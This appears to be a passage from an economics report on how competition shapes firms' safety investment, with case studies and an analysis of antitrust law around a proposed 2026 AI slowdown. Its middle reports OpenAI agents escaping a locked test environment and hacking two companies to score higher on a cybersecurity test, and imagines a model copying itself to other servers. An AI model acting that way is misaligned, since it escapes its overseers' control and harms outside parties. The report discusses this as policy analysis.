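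Customers cannot penalize a firm for risks they cannot see. A firm's reputation may partly make up for this, but in the models Trout reviews, reputation works less well as competition increases. Competition can also discourage safety research, which a firm must pay for in advance. If the research costs $100 million and is worth $2 per customer, a firm with 100 million customers gains $200 million and goes ahead. Four firms with 25 million customers each would gain only $50 million, so none would do it. But if customers readily switch between products, a visibly safer product can take business from its rivals, and firms may even spend more on safety than it is worth.

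All of this concerns harm to customers. Harm to outsiders is an externality, so market pressure to prevent it is weak however many sellers there are, though courts can add pressure by making the firm liable for damages. Pollution is the standard example, and the evidence on how concentration affects it is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin in which firms in concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicts it.

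### Hospitals: competing on what buyers can see

Some of the best evidence that competition can save lives comes from American hospitals. In 2000, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan published a study of elderly heart-attack patients on Medicare, the government's insurance programme, between 1985 and 1994. Medicare sets its own prices, so hospitals couldn't attract these patients by charging less. A good hospital draws patients from further away, which changes measured concentration, a problem similar to the one Demsetz raised. Kessler and McClellan avoided it by basing their measure on where patients would be expected to go given the distances, rather than where they actually went.

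In 1991, patients in the most concentrated markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the least concentrated ones, a difference of roughly 4 percent in the death rate. Competition also lowered costs in the 1990s, though it had tended to raise them in the 1980s.

England tried hospital competition twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, health authorities and some family doctors bought care for their patients and negotiated prices with hospitals. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times but had higher death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could see waiting times but had little information about deaths.

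From 2006, the government let patients choose their hospital and paid a fixed price for each treatment. Zack Cooper and colleagues found that heart-attack death rates then fell faster in more competitive areas, by about 0.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in competition. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper reached a similar conclusion. Allyson Pollock and other critics objected that ambulance crews, not patients, choose the hospital in a heart attack, so patient choice couldn't have saved those lives. The economists replied that competing for planned operations leads hospitals to improve their management generally, which also helps emergency patients.

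The change from negotiated to fixed prices plausibly explains the different results, since hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. But information about quality and health spending also improved between the two periods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing prices.

### Emissions tests: customers who want leniency

Fixing prices does not prevent misconduct when customers want something harmful. A driver whose car pollutes usually wants it to pass its emissions test, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million computerized tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but facilities could still attract customers by being lenient. Drivers whose cars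 failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and their repair business was worth far more than the test fee.

Each additional inspection facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing inspection by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, one more nearby rival led a facility to pass roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed.

Crowded areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for further signs of cheating. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, were no more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Nearby rivals made a difference for cars built before 2001, which were tested under looser rules that made it easier to erase fault codes and pass, but hardly any for newer cars. They also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely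 switch garages. New facilities responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. They badly needed customers, since about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

This is convincing evidence that competition encouraged cheating, but the effect was small. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that facilities passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Much of the cheating would probably have happened even without another garage nearby.

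More competition may not have this effect. In the model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2023), markets with many small firms resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction, though a slightly dirty exhaust probably provokes very little.

### Airlines, banks and reactors: how much a firm has to lose

A firm's finances also affect how much it spends on safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million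 departures.

The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. Lasting differences between airlines, such as managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents, cannot explain that result. The link was strongest at small airlines, while large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator, may leave them less freedom to cut costs.

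The study measured profits rather than competition. Rose found no rise in accident risk after Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, even though one might expect new rivals to push down fares and profits and so cause more accidents.

A later study complicates the result. Peter Madsen, a researcher at BYU, a university in Utah, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent departure from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers close to a target may be most tempted to spend less on safety, although Madsen doubts they do so consciously.

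Economists who study banks have focused on future profits. Deposit insurance protects savers if their bank fails, so they don't demand higher interest from a reckless one. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that American banks held back from risk because of the value of their charters, meaning the future profits they could expect from a licence to operate in a protected market. If a gamble would earn a bank $10 million with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise ruin it, the expected gain is $9 million and the expected loss is a tenth of the charter's value. A bank with a charter worth $100 million would refuse the gamble. If new competition cut the charter's value to $50 million, the bank would accept.

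Keeley studied large bank holding companies while states were relaxing limits on competition. Those with more market power, which he inferred from the ratio of market value to book value, held more capital against losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that this reasoning leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more for loans. Its customers keep less of the profit from a safe project and have more reason to try a risky one, so more of them default. In their model, concentration makes banks riskier. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later added that higher interest from the customers who repay helps a bank absorb its losses. With both effects in the model, adding competitors can reduce the risk of bank failure at first and increase it once there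 are many banks.

The nuclear industry is the closest of these cases to a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. Regulators still set prices for the other reactors. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares changes at the two groups and finds that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. Because these events are rare, the individual estimates are imprecise. A separate study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the reactors' electricity output also rose by about 10 percentage points.

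In a summary published the same year, Hausman suggests that the owners improved maintenance because a reactor that shuts down stops earning money. Regulated utilities had a weaker incentive because they could pass many of their costs on to customers. Hausman adds that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it may weaken at a plant whose owner expects to shut it soon. The data do not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

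In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither reports that competition made it worse.

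### What decides the direction

The table compares the industries on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Industry | What buyers could judge | Prices | Who bore the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals under Medicare | Some aspects of quality | Fixed | Patients | More competition, fewer deaths |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times | Negotiated | Patients | More competition, more deaths |
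| English hospitals, from 2006 | More than before | Fixed | Patients | More competition, fewer deaths |
| New York emissions tests | Leniency | Fixed | The public | More rivals, more false passes |
| US airlines | Crashes, but not maintenance | Regulated until 1978 | Mostly passengers | Lower profits, more accidents at small airlines |
| US banks | Little, and insured savers had no need to look | Partly regulated | Deposit insurer and other lenders | Disputed |
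| US nuclear plants | Almost nothing about safety | Set by the market after sale | Workers and neighbours | Safety no worse after deregulation |

Some of the best results, and one of the worst, come from markets with fixed prices. Firms that cannot compete on price compete harder on whatever else customers want, which may be good care or a false certificate.

Nuclear power shows that competition need not be dangerous, even when buyers can't see how safe a plant is and much of the harm would fall on other people. Because the regulator could close an unsafe reactor, risks to the neighbours also threatened the owner's profits. The more a reactor earned, the more its owner would lose if it were closed.

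### How frontier AI compares

Customers of AI developers can see everyday faults. Public rankings show how often models invent facts, and reviewers report on how well models write code. Trout therefore expects competition to lead developers to work hard on these faults, since a developer that eliminated them would win many customers. Businesses find it harder to judge what will happen when they use a model throughout their operations. Customers learn almost nothing from ordinary use about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

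Trout thinks developers neglect these rarer dangers. The evidence includes press reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. These facts are consistent with competitive pressure, but none of them comes from comparing developers who face more competition with those who face less.

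No regulator sets the price of AI models, so developers can compete by charging less. English hospitals competed on price in the 1990s, and they are a worrying precedent because they cut back on what buyers weren't checking. But computing costs have fallen so fast that an AI developer can lower its price without cutting back on testing.

Who bears the harm depends on the accident. If a coding agent crashes a customer's computer systems, the customer can sue or leave. Trout also imagines a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes, whose victims may have no connection with the developer. Some customers may prefer a less safe model, as drivers prefer a lenient garage. A model that refuses fewer requests is more convenient for the person asking, but any resulting harm may fall on others.

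Frontier developers seem to have a lot to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 80 times its 2024 revenue. By Keeley's reasoning, the prospect of such large profits should make a company careful. But the banks he wrote about gave up only some immediate profit when they refused a gamble, while a young AI company might fail because it was too cautious.

Suppose that delaying a model's release for testing reduces a developer's chance of being ruined by an accident by 0.5 percentage points but increases its chance of being ruined by rivals by 2 points. If the company is worth $300 billion, the delay protects $1.5 billion of expected value and puts $6 billion at risk. Doubling the company's value would double both figures, so the developer would still release the model without the delay. A higher company value therefore encourages delay only if delay lowers the overall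 risk of ruin.

Trout makes a related point using a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms take too little care if they are more likely to fail because of low profits than because of accident claims. Many AI start-ups appear to be in that position. Google's other businesses probably make it less likely to fail because of low profits, but they also make an AI accident less likely to ruin it.

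### Liability and insurance

Liability could make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what it can afford. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. If a company with $20 billion could cause a disaster that does $200 billion of damage, a $1 billion safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. But it would save the company only $200 million in expected payments, so the company would not buy it.

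Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a claim of that size themselves. In 2025 many AI start-ups could not have, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors had still trusted them. Trout concludes that, for the leading developers, inability to pay damages is a smaller problem than the race for market share. This conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, but damage from the worst accidents could be many times larger, and few companies could pay for it. Even developers that could pay might release systems too early if they had a rival, as in the model by Choi and colleagues.

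Insurance can help by turning a rare, enormous loss into a regular bill. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, the premium would be at least $200 million a year. If better testing halved the risk, the developer could save $100 million a year. But the insurer would have to observe the testing and adjust the premium to match. Otherwise the developer would have less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident.

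Developers' existing insurance policies probably cover many of the smaller claims that AI has led to so far, such as those over false information or copyright. The policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers added more AI exclusions in 2025. Most developers therefore have no insurer with a reason to inspect their work for catastrophic risks.

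Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a single specialized insurer, preferably one the developers own jointly. Such an insurer would have no stake in which developer won the race, and it could pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Trout's model is the nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when plant operators set up an inspection body. Their jointly owned insurer now requires membership in that body and uses its inspections when setting premiums.

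There are reasons to doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though reactor operators already had liability insurance from a company that monitored them. Critics of regulation by insurance have found that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers and help policyholders avoid liability by hiding information. A single insurer would not have to compete for customers, but if the developers owned it, they would have some control over the body that judged them. An insurer would also have to price the risk of AI catastrophes without any past cases.

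### What nobody has measured yet

Studies of other industries can draw on accident records that AI lacks. Rose could use airline accidents partly because they are hard to conceal. Less serious incidents were far more common, at 87 per million departures, but Rose trusted the incident counts less because safety-conscious airlines may report more incidents. AI developers' published figures on their own failures would have the same weakness.

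These industries also had regulators with enforcement powers. New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits of emissions-testing facilities in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, yet some facilities still cheated. Studies of such industries show what competition does when firms must already meet a legal minimum. AI developers face fewer established safety requirements, so competition could have a larger effect on them, whether good or bad.

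In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment, and this was still largely true in late 2026. Choi and colleagues have since built a formal model, and Trout has analyzed incentives, but neither work measures how much developers spend on safety or how that spending changes when a rival appears. A study like Rose's would need several years of figures on each developer's finances and safety work, as well as a count of failures from someone other than the developers.

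## Agreements among a few AI developers to slow down

The structure-conduct-performance paradigm is best known for predicting that firms collude more easily when there are few of them. Although collusion on prices harms buyers, an agreement on safety might help the public. A developer willing to test its models for longer if its rivals did the same could do so under such an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace of development, and six days later four of their customers sued the companies over it.

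### How a cartel catches cheats

George Stigler asked in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) how members of a cartel would find out that one of them was cheating. All of them gain from a high price, but each gains more by secretly selling below it, so an agreement lasts only if the others can detect the discounts and respond. A seller can easily hide a discount in a private contract, so Stigler thought rivals would mostly have to infer it from the customers they lost.

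A firm that normally loses a fifth of its customers each year would expect to lose about 200 out of 1,000 small customers, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 25. A loss of 250 would be strong evidence that a rival was undercutting it. If the firm had ten large customers instead, it would expect to lose two, and losing four could easily be chance. Cartels therefore struggle when they sell to a few large buyers who bargain in private. They do best when a government buyer opens sealed bids in public, because every seller then learns what its rivals bid. Having few sellers also helps, since a cheat must take extra business from a handful of rivals, each of which loses enough to notice.

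Developers that agreed to slow down would have to monitor each other's model development, which is harder to see than lost customers. Releases are public, but a company can also train a stronger model and use it privately for research, and outsiders find it hard to judge how large a training run is. A limit on releases would be easy to police but wouldn't restrict private research, while a limit on training would require inspectors inside each company.

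### How patient the firms must be

Game theorists later worked out when the threat of retaliation is enough to hold a cartel together. Suppose N firms sell identical products at the same constant cost and set their prices once per period. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they split the monopoly profit, Π, equally. If one firm undercuts the others slightly, it takes almost all of Π for one period. The others then start a permanent price war, in which no firm makes a profit.

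The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for firms that are impatient or that doubt the market will last. A firm that keeps to the agreement forever can expect

(Π/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/[N(1 − δ)].

A firm that cheats gets Π once. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. In the earlier example of two firms with a unit cost of 40, the monopoly profit was 900, so each firm can earn 450 every period by keeping to the agreement or 900 once by breaking it. At a discount factor of 0.5, the two options are worth the same.

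Collusion is possible when the condition holds, but it may not happen, because selling at cost in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the other firms take T periods to notice it, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/N. With a discount factor of 0.9, two firms can sustain an agreement if cheating is noticed within six periods, but four firms can do so only if it is noticed within two.

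All of this assumes that the cheat will still face its rivals later. A developer that secretly speeds up might instead gain a lead that nobody can close, perhaps by using its AI to build better AI. Let p be the probability that one period of cheating wins the whole market for good. If the attempt fails, the price war follows as before. Cheating is then worth

Π + pδΠ/(1 − δ),

and the agreement holds only if

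δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)/(1 − p).

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which an agreement can last.

| Firms | No decisive lead possible | 10% chance of a decisive lead | 20% chance of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | No agreement lasts | No agreement lasts |

Once p reaches 1/N, which is 25 percent for four firms, no amount of patience will hold the cartel together, because patience makes a firm value a permanent monopoly more as well as its future share of the cartel's profits. Developers who believe that the first company to build a superhuman system will win everything are therefore bad candidates for a cartel, even if there are only four of them.

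However, fear of disaster might make developers keep to an agreement to slow down on terms that price-fixers would break. If the agreement collapses, they may face the catastrophe they were trying to avoid as well as the lost profits that price-fixers would face. Firms outside the agreement also limit what it can achieve, because customers of a slower American developer could switch to free Chinese models that are nearly as capable.

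### From the petition to the lawsuit

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

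The same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own training in response.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because of this incident and because AI had begun to greatly accelerate the building of its own successors. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he didn't ask them to stop training models.

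Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not. These evaluators would serve as the inspectors that an agreement on training requires. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

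He acknowledged that some of this coordination among companies would be "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate the talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei published the essay on September 12. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work. A day after that statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a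 Sherman Act lawsuit*).

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying U.S. subscribers (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. They say this agreement violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs want a court order against the agreement and treble damages (three times their proven losses).

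The complaint describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse them of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

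### The government's response

Three days before the suit, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In August he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the biggest competitive risks lay upstream, in chips, power and construction, according to *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If he was right, the developers were not colluding that summer, though firms that compete so hard also have the most to gain from agreeing to slow down.

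President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. ("Moat" is investors' slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.) This request goes much further than Amodei's waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and some of the public dispute comes from people arguing about different proposals.

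Congress had considered the idea before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a debate over whether the law needed an exemption at all. No court appears to have ruled on the *Buist* claims by early December, and the petition's international framework remained a proposal.

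The administration has relied on voluntary promises instead. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including all four defendants or their parent companies, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, but it doesn't limit the pace of development. In October, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves and called on Congress to act. She said big technology companies' attempts at self-regulation "have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

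### Three ways to pause

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, so the firms get no chance to justify them. A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because rivals agree not to develop or sell something.

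*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the risk depends on how the companies organize the pause. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, starts from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In that scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. All resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

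A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so section 1 hardly applies, but the pause may achieve little. Anthropic wrote in June that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. The best-known appeal for voluntary restraint, a 2023 open letter, called on developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

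A conditional pause is harder to classify. In the same June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A public offer like this is not an agreement, but a rival's reply might turn it into one. The FTC has even acted against offers that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a conference call with investors, which its main competitor could also hear, to state the company's terms for ending a price war.

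Companies could also make a pause conditional without dealing with one another directly. Each would sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Courts can also find a conspiracy among firms that deal only with a common partner. In 2000 an appeals court upheld such a finding about toy makers, each of which had agreed with the retailer Toys "R" Us to limit what it sold to discount clubs, on the understanding that the others would too.

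A binding agreement is the most likely to work but also carries the most legal risk. Like a cartel in Stigler's account, a pause needs clear terms and a way to catch cheats. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use commitments, inspections and penalties to prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be safer in court but would probably collapse as soon as one developer saw a chance to win.

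### Whether safety is a defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason, the companies would want to argue that slower development prevents disasters. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who bid against one another would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so a firm cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

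The Court did leave room for professional rules that make competition work better. If developers agreed to publish their test results in the same format, customers could compare models more easily, and a developer could win business by being careful. That agreement would have a good chance of being upheld under the rule of reason. An agreement to cap the size of training runs would be much harder to defend, because its benefit comes from reducing competition.

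Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not party to any sale. Only the severity of the harm clearly separates AI from engineering. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the defence.

The *Buist* plaintiffs also face obstacles. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by several firms is not enough. The companies could say that each had merely supported a policy, and the law generally protects rivals who lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, but it does not show whether the companies were discussing test methods or release dates. The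 plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which requires estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

Even a weak antitrust case can deter companies, because defending one takes years and treble damages for millions of subscribers could be enormous. If a friendlier administration promised not to sue, customers and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases.

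### Proposals for changing the rules

Fear of antitrust liability may already be limiting cooperation that has little to do with pauses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because of antitrust concerns, though they could also have been protecting trade secrets. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other kinds of joint work, such as reporting accidents to one another, sharing computing power for safety tests and setting common standards, none of which requires a developer to sell less or release later.

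Under its charter, OpenAI would take the more drastic step of agreeing to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival's project if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead observes that OpenAI could drop out of the race unilaterally, but would presumably need the rival's consent to help it. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an illegal agreement. The charter's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never carry it out.

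One remedy Felstead proposes is for Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The act's protections don't currently cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and when the process is public, temporary and open to review. Another proposal is for Congress to copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability.

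Officials could act without Congress. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not its chair, voted against the withdrawal, and in 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. A company with a particular plan can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the Department states its view of the plan.

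Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution. If the law made every developer stop when its model crossed a defined threshold, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. But Congress would have to choose the threshold, and Felstead sees no sign that it will do so soon.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts and published their answers without names on November 17. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that if officials began weighing safety against competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, they would soon have to weigh every other fashionable social goal too. At least one would have accepted an exemption,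 because any explicit coordination without one risked a slippery slope. The Chamber does not say how many experts held each view.

The experts and Felstead both want guidance and review letters, and both oppose a general exemption for AI companies. They differ mainly on whether Congress can write an exception that stays narrow. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposes a structure for safety talks. Joint testing has supporters on nearly every side, and the main disagreement is over whether companies should make an agreement on the pace of development.

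### Cartel or cure

Suppose four developers agree to release new models every eight months instead of every six. They save $12 billion a year on development, and their customers lose $15 billion because better models arrive later. If the slower pace also prevents $20 billion of expected harm to the public, society gains $17 billion (12 − 15 + 20). If it prevents only $1 billion of harm, society loses $2 billion. The developers' profit and their customers' loss are the same in both cases, so neither figure shows whether the agreement is a harmful cartel or a remedy for a race to the bottom. That depends on how much harm the agreement prevents, which nobody can measure directly.

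The developers' sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. Developers who honestly fear AI could sign an agreement that badly hurts their customers and makes nobody safer, and greedy developers could sign one that prevents a disaster.

How the companies use the time would be more informative. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers in a race move engineers from safety to speed, so an agreement that ended the race should lead them to move engineers back. If developers slowed down and safety staffing stayed the same, the $12 billion would just be profit. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check safety staffing, if they were free to publish what they found.

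Developers have no safety reason to include prices or harmless features in an agreement. The agreement should specify which test results trigger a pause and which end it, and any developer that passes the same tests should be free to join and compete. Amodei's essay proposes both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. A general limit on progress is harder to distinguish from a cartel than common standards are, because it would also delay harmless improvements.

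A slower fall in AI prices would not by itself show that developers had agreed on prices. Customers have often got cheaper AI by switching to a newer model, as when OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 at a far lower price than GPT-4. Fewer releases would therefore slow the fall even if the companies never discussed prices. But if developers stopped cutting prices on models that they had already tested and released, safety could not explain it.

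A company that takes costly precautions before its rivals agree to anything looks less like a cartel member, since a firm that only wanted to collude would wait for the others. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators on its own and delayed its next training run in November. It had also asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. These actions support its account of its motives, though a company can also take small precautions to help its reputation.

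Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. It had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every developer in its current position would suit the leader best. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would also protect its members' commercial advantage, but so would any agreement that companies could be expected to keep. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and that objection would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good.

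Records of the private talks would be better evidence than any of these public signs. If *Buist* gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages and notes from the weeks before Lehane's announcement. Messages or notes about test failures and safeguards would support the companies, while those about release dates, prices or keeping others out would support the plaintiffs.

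Market structure explains only part of what happened in 2026. Having so few leading developers surely made it easier for them to respond to one another within a day. But the frontier was about as concentrated in 2024, when none of them was proposing a joint slowdown. Amodei says an earlier pause would have made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his mind because of faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which affected the number of firms.

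## What chipmakers and cloud providers can make developers do

Developers that agree with one another to pause risk an antitrust suit, but most of them get their computing from the same few companies. If one of those suppliers made careful testing a condition of sale, it could hold all its customers to the same standard without any deal between rivals. It could do this through prices, investments, contract terms or a refusal to supply. But suppliers make their money by selling computing, so they need a reason to risk losing sales.

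### The price of computing

The bluntest tool is the price that every developer pays. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. Write Xₚ and Xₛ for the computing a developer spends on each. Its performance p and its odds s of not causing a disaster are then

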